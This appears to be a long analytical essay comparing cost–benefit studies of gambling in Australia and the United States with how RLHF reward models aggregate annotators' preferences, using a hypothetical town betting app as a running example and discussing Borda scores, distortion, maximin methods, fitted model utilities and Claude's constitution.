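The Commission next had to decide what problem gamblers get for their money. They lost $3.56 billion in 1997–98. The Commission estimated that they would have lost $438 million, or about $1,500 each, if they had gambled like regular recreational players. It based this on the median recreational player because a few very heavy players raise the average. It then credited problem gamblers with an ordinary consumer surplus on the $438 million. It counted the rest of the money, minus a little for the satisfaction they got from it, as a loss to them.

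The same steps work for the betting app. A heavy bettor would get $150 of enjoyment from the first $100 lost, as a light bettor does. With an elasticity of 1, the Commission's formula adds only $50 for the other $9,900. Each heavy bettor therefore pays $10,000 for $200 of enjoyment, and the town's total is −$81,000.

For Australia as a whole, problem gamblers' spending, taken at face value, implied that they gained between $1.4 billion and $3.8 billion. After the adjustment, they lost $2.7 billion under both price elasticities the Commission used (1.3 and 0.8). If gamblers respond less to price, their normal gambling is worth more to them but their excess gambling is worth less, and at these two elasticities the effects almost cancel out.

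| $ million, 1997–98 (rounded) | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational gamblers' surplus | +2,745 | +4,460 |
| Problem gamblers' net loss | −2,692 | −2,696 |
| Taxes, licence fees and community contributions | +4,312 | +4,312 |
| Social costs of problem gambling | −5,586 | −1,800 |
| **Total** | **−1,221** | **+4,277** |

The largest social cost is distress to problem gamblers' families, which the Commission valued at between $756 million and $2.9 billion. If families' losses were not counted, even the worst case would be a gain of about $1.7 billion. Divorce and separation, depression and suicide attempts make up most of the rest. Police, courts and prisons come to only $14 million. The Commission left out completed suicides because it couldn't put a figure on them. It also reduced its estimates to allow for people whose troubles began before their gambling, though it rejected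 the industry's suggestion that the link between gambling and such troubles might be spurious.

Public revenue affects the result even more. Without the $4.3 billion that went mainly to governments, the total would range from about −$5.5 billion to −$35 million. That money belongs in the total because it pays for services that Australians use. But the Commission says that people would have spent their gambling money elsewhere if the industry had not expanded. Some of that spending would have raised tax too, so counting all of the gambling revenue as a gain probably overstates the benefit.

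### Why the national total is a poor guide

The range is wide because the worst case combines the smallest benefits with the largest costs, and the best case does the reverse. The Australian Hotels Association complained that a government would be ridiculed for forecasting a budget surplus of between zero and $5 billion, roughly the range in the Productivity Commission's draft report. The Commission replied that a budget adds up recorded sums of money, whereas it had to put a value on emotions. It also warned against treating the middle of the range as the most likely figure.

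People misused the draft figures anyway. One industry group reported the consumer benefits and omitted the social costs. A participant on the other side urged the Commission to find a net cost, because that would help the public case for curbing the industry.

Blandy and Hawke (1999), two economists working for the politician Nick Xenophon, wrote *Additional Estimate of the Costs and Benefits of the Gambling Industries*. They objected to the assumption that problem gamblers would respond to prices like anyone else once their spending fell to a normal level. Their recalculation of the draft's figures put the benefit at just under $5 billion, while the draft's highest estimate of the costs was $5.2 billion. At that estimate, a fairly modest change in how problem gamblers value their betting turned a net benefit into a net loss.

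The results for each type of gambling are more informative. The Commission got them by dividing the social costs according to how much problem gamblers lost on each type.

| Type of gambling | Problem gamblers' share of losses | Net result, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 6% | +1,126 to +1,464 |
| Scratchcards | 19% | +145 to +243 |
| Casino table games | 11% | +431 to +723 |
| Betting on racing and sport | 33% | −201 to +617 |
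| Gaming machines | 42% | −2,634 to +1,122 |
| Other, mainly keno | 25% | −73 to +127 |

The national total could be a loss only because of gaming machines. All other forms of gambling together produce a net gain of about $1.4 billion to $3.2 billion. Lotteries show a clear gain, and their lead is large enough to hold despite the Commission's rough method of dividing up the costs. The figures for scratchcards, casinos and keno are less certain, because the survey found few problem gamblers who played them.

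A government can't tell from the total for gaming machines, even an accurate one, whether to have more of them or fewer. The first machines in a town may give a lot of pleasure, and the last few may do more harm than good while the total is still positive. A total of −$5,000 for the betting app also doesn't show that the town should close it. A limit on stakes might reduce the heavy bettors' losses and leave the light bettors' fun intact, but an AI that compared only "app" with "no app" would never consider a limit.

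A second inquiry, the Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), estimated that there were around 115,000 problem gamblers and another 280,000 people at moderate risk. Its categories differ from those of 1999, so the figures don't show whether the problem had grown. The later inquiry also warned that percentages of the adult population can mislead, because most adults don't gamble regularly on anything risky. In the 1999 survey, for example, problem gamblers were 2.1 per cent of adults but 15 per cent of people who regularly gambled on something other than lotteries.

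A smaller study also produced a range that included zero. The *Fifth Social and Economic Impact Study of Gambling in Tasmania 2021*, published by Tasmanian Times, reports that the first study in that series estimated an annual net benefit between −$80 million and $97 million, in 2020–21 prices.

### Estimates that leave out enjoyment

Health researchers usually count only the harm, and their totals are much larger. *The social costs of gambling to Victoria, 2023* (Browne, Tulloch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that gambling cost the state $14.1 billion in 2022–23 (range $12.7 billion to $17.0 billion). That is nearly twice the $7.4 billion that gamblers lost.

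The largest part of the Victorian total is excess spending, which is how much more at-risk gamblers lose than they would if they gambled like people without problems. The Commission made a similar assumption, but it also credited recreational gamblers with a surplus and counted the tax on excess spending as a gain to the public. The Victorian total does neither, and it subtracts none of the $2.47 billion the state collected in gambling taxes and levies that year.

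The next largest part is lost quality of life. In a state survey, about 368,000 adults, or 7 per cent, reported at least one harm from their own gambling, such as missing a bill. To estimate how much the most severe harm lowers quality of life, the researchers used studies that had asked experts or affected people directly how bad it was. Direct questions can exaggerate mild harms, so for the steps between mild and severe they used general health questionnaires, which don't ask people whether gambling caused their problems. They valued a full year of healthy life at $97,435, which was Australia's economic output per person. For many items they took off 20 per cent for harm that might have happened without gambling.

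Most of the lost quality of life among gamblers comes from people who reported only one to three harms, because there are so many such people. The total therefore depends on adding up small losses. Someone who accepts a relevance threshold, under which minor claims don't count against serious ones, might discard many of these losses even if they care deeply about the worst-off gamblers. A utilitarian would count all the losses, but would then have to explain why the small pleasures of recreational gamblers don't also add up.

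Other people bear $3.8 billion of the cost, or 26.6 per cent, according to the State Government of Victoria's *Factsheet 2 Costs by bearer* (2025). The total still omits the effect on children's quality of life, mainly for lack of data, and so gives that harm a weight of zero. As in the Commission's results, lotteries do little damage. The State Government of Victoria's *Factsheet 4 Total costs by product* (2025) attributes only $411 million to lotteries and scratchcards, although 40 per cent of adults buy them.

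An earlier study of Victoria put the cost in 2014–15 at about $7 billion. The later estimate is about twice that, partly because of inflation and partly because it puts a higher value on a healthy year. The earlier study's value was only $47,938, even after adjusting for inflation. But some of the increase reflects greater harm. Gamblers' losses rose from $5.8 billion to $7.4 billion, and Browne and colleagues found that these losses fell on fewer people, who lost larger amounts. Losses on betting tripled, from $847 million to $2.6 billion.

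Some studies count more than excess spending. The Australian Government's *Wagering Advertising Reform* (2026) relies on an estimate that betting on racing and sport cost the country $26.8 billion in 2023. The estimate includes all $7.5 billion that bettors lost, even the $2.5 billion lost by people whose betting carried no measured risk. Those people's losses and the harms attributed to them make up $6.6 billion of the total. The total leaves out any enjoyment people got from betting.

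Applied to the betting app, the three methods give very different answers:

| Method | Calculation for the app | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity Commission | Enjoyment, revenue and harm, with heavy bettors' enjoyment cut to $200 each | −$81,000 |
| Victorian study, before any 20 per cent discount | 20 × $9,900 of excess spending, plus $80,000 of harm to relatives | −$278,000 |
| National betting estimate | All $290,000 lost, plus $80,000 of harm to relatives | −$370,000 |

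The gambling industry has objected to studies that count gambling's costs but not its benefits. *Costs without benefits* (2019), which TDB Advisory wrote for New Zealand's Gaming Machine Association, is subtitled "A two-sided review of a one-sided analysis of gambling". The association had an obvious interest in the matter. The Productivity Commission, which had none, also thought it unrealistic to treat everything problem gamblers spend as a cost, but it was equally critical of taking that spending at face value.

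Governments can still use harm totals. *The economic cost of gambling-related harm in England* (2023) includes separate analyses of homelessness and employment harms, which could help a government plan its services. The Victorian researchers used their totals to compare policies. Western Australia allows gaming machines in only one casino, and the researchers estimate that a similar restriction would save Victoria $4.34 billion a year, before subtracting the enjoyment that recreational players would lose.

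### What happened when officials compared two policies

The same Australian analysis handles transfers much better in its assessment of advertising, which compares a full ban on betting advertisements with a package of partial restrictions. Under a full ban, bettors would lose $109.5 million less each year, and betting companies would take in $109.5 million less. The companies would also save $139.2 million on advertising, which broadcasters, sports and websites would lose. Both transfers cancel out in the total. The net benefit is $217.6 million a year, made up of a $222.6 million reduction in harm to health, relationships, mental wellbeing, work and finances, minus $5 million for enforcement.

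The bettors' enjoyment is still missing. The model predicts that partial restrictions would reduce risky betting, but that no-risk and low-risk bettors would spend $20 million more. The Australian Government welcomes this as a sign of more people betting safely, yet its figures count the extra betting as $54.3 million of additional cost because they include none of its benefits. An AI maximising the published total would therefore try to stop people from betting safely.

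The officials didn't follow the total either. They recommended the partial restrictions, which had a net benefit of only $107.1 million, because they feared that a full ban would damage local news and community sport. They had no figure for that damage, so the total left it out. They may have been right, but an optimiser given the same total would have chosen the full ban.

### American bettors who expect to break even

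Estimates of consumer surplus assume that people know what they are paying. Brown and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment on sports betting in the United States, where most states have legalised it since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling. They recruited people who bet heavily and had them link their betting accounts to the study so they could see every result. Over two months, participants predicted their future results in three surveys.

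On average, participants predicted that they would break even, but they lost 7.5 cents per dollar. The size of the error varied widely. About 9 per cent of participants were too pessimistic, while 10 per cent overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar. The most optimistic tended to favour parlays, which combine several bets and pay out only if all of them win.

To measure self-control, the researchers offered participants a bonus for betting less in future. A person who expects to bet more than they would like should value the bonus for the help in betting less as well as for the money. Participants valued it 12 per cent more than they would have without a self-control problem. In cents per dollar staked, the self-control problem was much smaller than over-optimism.

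These findings cast some doubt on the betting-app example, which assumes that light bettors know what they lose. Suppose instead that they expect to break even, and that the $150 they would have paid includes $100 of winnings that never come. The fun is then worth only $50, each light bettor is $50 worse off instead of $50 better off, and the total with heavy bettors at informed value falls from −$5,000 to −$95,000. This may overstate the losses of people who bet a few times a year, since the experiment studied frequent bettors. But an AI that inferred enjoyment from spending would mistake expected winnings for enjoyment whenever a bettor misjudged the odds in this way.

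Brown and colleagues estimate that the single tax rate with the greatest net benefit to bettors and society is 4.97 cents per dollar staked, compared with an average of about 2 cents in 2023. It would reduce betting by 31 per cent. Because a single rate taxes people who understand the odds as much as people who don't, it would achieve only about half the benefit of a policy that could target each person's mistakes.

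Two remedies that betting companies favour did little in the experiment. Showing people their past results didn't make them less optimistic, because they already had a fair idea of how they had done but expected to do better next time. Offering binding limits helped some people, but many who knew they had a self-control problem chose not to set one.

The recommended tax leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way:

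- **Harm to other people.** The calculation corrects mistakes that bettors make about their own interests. If betting also hurts relatives or creditors, the best tax is higher.
- **Bettors outside the sample.** Participants had more education than typical weekly bettors and showed less bias on simple survey measures. Including more typical bettors would probably raise the tax.
- **Severe problem gambling.** Counting people who have lost control would raise the estimated damage, but the effect on the tax is unclear. The Productivity Commission thought that most problem gamblers barely respond to price, in which case a higher tax would mostly take more money from people who are already in trouble.

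Lotteries seem to be different. Brown and colleagues report that a 2021 study of American state lotteries by Lockwood and co-authors found that buyers do not on average overestimate what a ticket will return. Lottery players have little reason to think one set of numbers is better than another, whereas sports fans hear experts argue about the next match all week and can easily come to believe they know who will win. The Australian results also favoured lotteries, but because so little of the money came from problem gamblers. A designer who used one rule for how much to trust gamblers' spending would therefore get either lotteries or sports betting wrong.

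### Debt, savings and violence

American states legalised sports betting at different times, so researchers can compare places that had just allowed it with places that hadn't yet. Hollenbeck and co-authors did this in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, using credit records for about 7 million people. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points in states that allowed any legal sports betting, and by about 12 points in states that already had betting shops or casinos and then added online betting. Bankruptcies and missed payments on credit cards and car loans also rose. The sample represents consumers in general, including people who never bet, so the effect on bettors is presumably larger.

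Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, used household transaction records and found that people who took up online betting paid for it by saving less rather than by cutting back on other gambling or purchases. Their bets replaced investments that would have made money on average. The damage was concentrated in households already short of money, whose credit card debt rose and who overdrew their accounts more often.

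These are serious harms, and the comparison between states is fairly convincing evidence that betting caused them. But they don't establish that legal betting made people worse off overall. A family that borrows for an expensive holiday also ends up with less in the bank and a lower credit score, and may think the holiday was worth it. As Brown and colleagues point out, neither study tests whether bettors took the financial costs into account when they decided to bet. The experiment suggests that many did not, which makes the savings and credit results more worrying than they would be alone. But an analyst can't simply add the lost savings to the betting losses, because they are largely the same money.

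Violence is different, because the victim didn't choose the bet. The Australian Government cites research in which people at moderate risk from gambling had 2.7 times the usual odds of suffering family violence and 2.6 times the odds of committing it. Drinking or poverty could lead to both gambling and violence, so these comparisons don't show how much of the violence gambling causes. Any violence it does cause should be counted in full, even if gamblers bet rationally.

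To include violence in a total, an analyst also needs a number of cases and a value for each. In 1999 the Productivity Commission estimated that 700 people were affected each year and valued the violence at $2.8 million to $8.3 million, less than 0.2 per cent of its estimate of gambling's social costs. At that value, the pleasure of a few weeks of lottery tickets would outweigh a year of violence. Many people would take this as evidence that the value is wrong, or that violence shouldn't be in the same sum as entertainment. Someone who puts a cap on individual losses could oppose a form of gambling because of the violence it causes, without a national total.

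None of the national totals uses income weights. The Productivity Commission was uneasy about setting recreational gamblers' very small individual gains against problem gamblers' much larger losses. It also doubted the usual defence of adding up gains and losses this way, which is that the people who benefit could compensate those who are harmed, because it thought paying cash to a problem gambler was misplaced even in theory.

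| Study | Who counts | What counts | How it is combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity Commission, all gambling, 1997–98 | Gamblers, their families, employers and governments | Enjoyment, with problem gamblers' cut to near a recreational level; public revenue; harm | Plain sum of dollars | −$1.2 billion to +$4.3 billion |
| Browne and colleagues, Victoria, 2022–23 | At-risk gamblers, people close to them, government and the community | Excess spending and harm; no enjoyment or tax revenue | Plain sum, with one price for every healthy year | Cost of $14.1 billion |
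| Australian Government, all betting, 2023 | Bettors and people they harm | All money lost, plus harm; no enjoyment | Plain sum of dollars | Cost of $26.8 billion |
| Australian Government, full advertising ban | The same people, plus betting companies, media, sports and the regulator | Changes in losses, advertising income and harm; no enjoyment | Plain sum of dollars | +$217.6 million a year |
| Brown and colleagues, US sports betting | Mainly frequent bettors | Enjoyment, corrected for over-optimism and weak self-control | Sum of corrected surplus | Best tax of 4.97 US cents per dollar staked |
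| *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* | US consumers with credit records | Credit scores and signs of excessive debt | Average effect of legalisation | Scores down 0.7 points, or about 12 with online betting; no welfare total |
| Baker and colleagues | US households | Savings, investment, debt and overdrafts | Average effect of legalisation | Lower savings, more debt in constrained households; no welfare total |

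## What training on human feedback adds up

Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences face the same choices as the gambling researchers. They make these choices through how they train the chatbots, but seldom write them down.

### Fitting one score to many people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), it predicts that an annotator will prefer y with probability

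σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95 per cent chance. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

Each answer gets one score, no matter who compared it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors around a shared view. That is reasonable when annotators are checking a sum, but much less so when they disagree about betting. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the resulting scores the utility function of a "mythical" user, a person whose tastes best explain everybody's choices.

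### Why the fitted score is a vote count

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to what a town should do about betting: ban it, cap the stakes or leave it unrestricted. Of the annotators, 55 rank unrestricted betting first, a cap second and a ban last. The other 45 rank a cap first, a ban second and unrestricted betting last.

| Answer | Wins against ban | Wins against cap | Wins against open betting | Average win rate | Fitted score |
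|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | – | 0% | 45% | 22.5% | −0.99 |
| Cap | 100% | – | 45% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Open betting | 55% | 55% | – | 55% | 0 |

An answer's average win rate is its Borda score, after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. The fitted scores rank the three answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that this always happens in an idealised case, where the developer knows the true win rate for every pair and can give each answer any score. It runs as follows, if every pair is equally likely to come up:

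1. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The fit minimises the sum, over all pairs, of −P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)). This sum is large when the model gives a low probability to choices that annotators often make.
2. At the minimum, a small change to one answer's score can't reduce the sum. Differentiating with respect to r(y) shows that this requires the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z to equal the average of P(y, z) over all z.
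3. The average of P(y, z) is y's Borda score. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the win rate that the model predicts for y. So the fit gets every answer's average win rate right, even where it gets individual pairs wrong.
4. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers, counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. Then y's Borda score is f(r(y)). The function f is the same for every answer and always rises with t, so a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score.

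In the example, the fitted scores imply that a cap beats open betting 63 per cent of the time, although it wins 45 per cent. The rule is also the points system that breaks Arrow's independence condition. If the ban were removed from the list, open betting would beat the cap by 55 to 45 and rank first.

The Borda rule favours answers that nearly everyone can accept over answers with a narrower majority behind them, and critics say it rewards blandness. The result seems good here, since nobody ranks the cap last, but it is fragile. Many developers replace each split among annotators with the majority's choice before fitting, which looks like cleaning the data. A 55–45 win then counts as much as a unanimous one, so the town's policy would change from the cap to open betting, which wins both of its contests.

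The list of answers matters too. A language model usually writes the answers, and it may word the same one in many ways. Suppose nine of the answers recommend a cap in slightly different words. Each is compared mostly with near-copies of itself and wins half of those comparisons, which lowers its average win rate to 54.5 per cent, just below open betting's 55. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though a designer still has to define resemblance.

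### Overruling a unanimous preference

In the idealised case, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always gets the higher score. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Luise Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that such a model can give the lower score to the answer everyone prefers, even with complete data from every annotator.

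Suppose 100 annotators judge answers that differ in how clear they are and how strongly they support betting. All of them like clarity. Sixty like support for betting and 40 dislike it, but all 100 care as much about one point of support as about 20 points of clarity.

| Answer | Clarity | Support for betting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 11 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 3 |

Everyone prefers B to A, because B is clearer and otherwise the same. On every other pair, people split 60–40 in favour of the answer that is more supportive of betting. If the score must be a weighted sum of support for betting and clarity, the best-fitting weights are about +0.17 per point of support and −0.007 per point of clarity, so A scores higher than B.

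The negative weight on clarity comes from C, which beats A and B as often as D does, even though it has only a third of D's support for betting. A weighted sum can fit those results better by rewarding C for being unclear. The unanimous preference for B favours a positive weight, but it has little effect on the fit because A and B differ by only one point of clarity. Reward models in use have far more flexible formulas than this one. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extends the result to richer kinds of reward model, though that doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

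### A mild majority and a badly hurt minority

Even a perfect fit can hide how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the betting app's 960 bettors and relatives act as annotators and compare two answers to the question of whether the town should keep the app. Each picks the answer that is better for them. The 900 light bettors, who gain $50 a year each, choose "keep". The 20 heavy bettors, who lose $6,000 each at informed value, and the 40 relatives, who lose $2,000 each, choose "close". "Keep" wins 94 per cent of the time, and its score is higher by ln(900 ÷ 60), or about 2.7. But the effects on these 960 people add up to

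45,000 − 120,000 − 80,000 = −$155,000.

The score would be the same whether each heavy bettor lost $60 or $60,000. If the heavy bettors judged the app as favourably as their spending suggests, they would also choose "keep", and the score would be even higher.

Training on the score can exaggerate the majority's lead. Developers normally penalise the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × score gap), where β increases as the developer optimises harder. A chatbot that originally gave both answers equally often would favour "keep" by 15 to 1 with β at 1, and by 3,375 to 1 with β at 3.

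Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, and because people waver more when they care less, their choices reveal a little about how strongly they feel. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose utilities for two answers differ by 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 5 does so 99 per cent of the time. Larger differences hardly change the choices. Suppose that, of 100 people, 68 favour keeping the app by 1 and 32 favour closing it by 5. Each answer wins about half the comparisons, so win rates alone cannot distinguish this population from one in which nobody cares, even though closing the app is better by an average of 0.92 per person.

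### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage with a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any version of the chatbot could achieve by the average utility that the trained one achieves, and look for the population that makes this ratio largest. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can have more than one unit at stake. Someone with a utility gap of u between two answers picks the better one with probability σ(η × u), where η describes how decisive people are. The higher η is, the more each comparison resembles a vote, which doesn't show how much the voter cares.

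| Method | Worst-case distortion, chatbot free to change | Worst-case distortion, chatbot held close to its original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about η ÷ 2 | At least about η ÷ 2 |
| RLHF | Between about η and a multiple of η² | Grows at least exponentially with η, and can have no limit at all |
| Nash learning | About η ÷ 2 | About η ÷ 2 |

With η at 5, every method that gets one comparison from each person achieves, in the worst case, only about 40 per cent of the best possible average. RLHF can fall short of that best average by any factor when the developer chooses the two answers in a comparison as a pair instead of drawing them independently. These results are for populations constructed to be as difficult as possible for the methods, so they limit what the methods can guarantee but don't show how they usually perform.

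A second comparison from each person can help show how strong people's preferences are. Suppose two answers each win half the time. With one comparison per person, the developer can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or the population is split into two camps with strong, opposite views. If each person judged the same pair twice, indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time and people with strong views almost never would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. A developer could then optimise the sum, the Nash product or another rule. The time people take to answer also carries some information about the intensity of their preferences.

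The developer has to keep each person's answers together, though. Gölz and colleagues prove that the η ÷ 2 limit still applies to both RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes more comparisons, because those methods use only the overall win rates, which don't show which answers came from the same person.

### Methods that make the rule explicit

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a chatbot whose answers would win at least half of all comparisons against any other chatbot's, without giving answers a score. If majority preferences run in a circle, so that each of three answers beats the next by the same margin, the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. Any score would have to contradict at least one of those majority preferences. But if one answer beats every other by a majority, the chatbot always gives that answer, however little the majority cares. Nash learning has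 the lowest distortion that can be guaranteed from win rates alone, but it still doesn't protect a small minority.

Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed a maximin method, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It fits separate reward models to groups of people with different preferences, then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more general method. They estimate each person's preferences from their own choices, as a set of weights on features of the options. They summarise a model by its "impact", a list of the average amounts by which its decisions raise or lower each feature. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. Total welfare is therefore also a weighted sum of these amounts, which makes it easy to maximise under limits such as a minimum level of welfare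 for every individual or group. The solution is the same as maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

Under this analysis, RLHF has the same effects as picking a random annotator for each question and following that annotator's choice. It would keep the betting app with a probability of 94 per cent. The table applies each rule to the same 960 people and shows their expected gains compared with a coin toss.

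| Rule | Chance of keeping the app | Each light bettor | Each heavy bettor | Each relative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as a random annotator | 94% | +$22 | −$2,625 | −$875 | −$67,800 |
| Nash learning | 100% | +$25 | −$3,000 | −$1,000 | −$77,500 |
| Maximin on gains | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Highest total | 0% | −$25 | +$3,000 | +$1,000 | +$77,500 |
| Highest total, with nobody losing more than $10 | 30% | −$10 | +$1,200 | +$400 | +$31,000 |

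The limit on harm protects the light bettors here, who have the least to lose, and it costs the town $46,500. Maximin has a similar problem, because any departure from the coin toss makes somebody worse off. If maximin were applied to how well off people are instead of what they gain, it would favour closing the app to protect the relatives. Limits on harm do better when a model answers many questions, since a person who loses on one can gain on another.

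Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on people's choices in four settings: allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, judging chatbot answers, and deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in a version of the trolley problem. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. When the model maximised total welfare, some of these annotators did worse than they would have under random choices, and the same happened under RLHF. Setting a minimum level of welfare kept everyone at or above it, but average welfare dropped as the minimum rose. Most of that drop was due to a few people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's.

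In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which considerations mattered but differed in how strongly they felt. In the chatbot and self-driving car data, their preferences pointed in different directions. None of the four settings had the betting app's extreme pattern, where a few people have far more at stake than everyone else. This is somewhat reassuring about the worst-case results, but the method's estimates of intensity need care because it infers strength of feeling from how consistently people choose. Someone who chooses consistently but has little at stake can look like someone with a great deal at stake.

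### When the annotators are not the people affected

The people who chose between kidney patients were not waiting for those kidneys. The minimum level of welfare that the method guarantees them is a limit on how far the model can depart from the choices they would have made. This guarantee would not protect a patient whom every participant ranked last.

The same gap exists for most chatbots. Annotators compare answers to prompts that other people wrote, and they are rarely affected by the answers themselves. A heavy bettor's wife is unlikely to be rating the answers her husband gets, so training leaves her out, as the app's customer records did. Some researchers propose training a separate reward model for each user to handle disagreement. This could make the gap worse, because the husband's model would fit his preferences more closely and still contain nothing about hers.

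Researchers can also state a rule openly and still leave the same people out. *GTAlign*, a training method from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), rewards a chatbot for the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the chatbot's. The user's welfare depends on the quality of the answer and on how long it takes to arrive and read. The chatbot's depends on quality, length and how well it reasons about the exchange. Users in a small study were 11 per cent more satisfied with the results. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues call this measure "social welfare", although it includes only the user and the chatbot.

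One partial remedy is to ask annotators about results for everyone affected. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for donor hearts in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people to compare whole systems by measures such as deaths on the waiting list, results after transplants and equity, whereas earlier studies had asked which of two patients should get an organ. After about 40 comparisons per participant, the researchers combined the answers into a single utility function and searched for the policy that maximised it. Their policy achieved 95 per cent of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have, compared with 66 per cent for current American policy. Participants were still judging on the patients' behalf, but they were at least judging what happens to patients. For the betting app, annotators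 would compare towns by bettors' enjoyment, ruined households and harm to relatives, without having to know which policy produces which result.

### The weights inside trained models

Trained models also show trade-offs between people that nobody deliberately chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They fitted utilities to the answers, much as developers fit a reward model, and calculated exchange rates, the number of lives in one group that a model treated as equal to one life in another. In OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), a life in the United States counted for less than a life in China, and a life in China counted for less than a life in Pakistan.

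An AI that acted on such utilities would maximise a weighted sum whose unequal weights no one had defended. It is less clear whether models do act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits similar scales, one of which gives +3.23 to saving 60 humans, +2.51 to saving 60 giraffes and +2.17 to saving one human. It then tests whether models do better work when the outcome at stake is one they rate highly rather than one they rate low. More than half of the 8,400 blind quality comparisons were ties, and work done for higher-rated outcomes was not clearly better. The outcomes were far apart on the fitted scales, by 2.18 on average, so a lack of contrast between them doesn't explain the result.

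This finding is evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues in everything it does. It is weaker evidence about how a model decides directly who gets help, because those decisions closely resemble the questions used to fit the utilities.

Measurements of this kind can also be unstable, so a designer who takes a model's moral weights from one survey could get different weights the following week. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl on two moral dilemmas. In the trolley case, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several. In the footbridge case, saving them requires pushing someone into its path. Models trained to reason step by step again chose to sacrifice one person more often than GPT-4o did, but the exact figures changed. GPT-4o endorsed diverting the trolley in 30 per cent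 of its answers, compared with 42 per cent in the original study. Nine days later, the same model endorsed it only 14 per cent of the time when given the same prompt. Another model, o3-mini, gave no usable answer to the footbridge case 89 per cent of the time.

Some comparisons, such as which errors are worse, are steadier. In *UtilityBench* (2026), language models and 25 people ranked 1,500 errors by how serious their consequences would be. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Agreement improved as the researchers combined more judgements, which suggests that part of the gap was noise. But agreeing on which errors are worse doesn't settle how many minor ones add up to a serious one. In the heart-transplant study, language models that had read participants' own explanations predicted their choices no better than a simple weighted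 sum did, so a designer has little reason to replace people's answers with a model's guesses.

### The rules that developers publish

Companies also write down how they want their models to treat people. Halpern and colleagues note that written principles move the problem of aggregation from feedback to the principles themselves, because somebody has to combine different people's principles and decide what happens when two conflict.

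Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document of this kind. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should only take into account, such as someone on the other side of a negotiation. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect other people. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and how directly Claude would cause it.

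Under that list, the relatives of heavy bettors would count too, since they are vulnerable and consented to nothing. But the list doesn't set the relative weights of its items. Severity favours the 20 heavy bettors and breadth favours the 900 light ones, so Claude has to judge between them. Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgement to fixed rules in most cases because rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and they accept that the results are harder to predict and check. They suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. If 20 of the 1,000 people asking for betting tips had lost control of their gambling, Claude would again have to weigh many small gains against a few severe losses.

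The constitution leans towards autonomy when users take risks with their own lives. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. But Claude should also care about users' long-term wellbeing and avoid the kind of engagement that people return to out of compulsion. Businesses that build products on Claude also can't have it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency. A betting company could therefore use Claude to explain odds, but not to tell a losing customer falsely that a special offer was about to expire.

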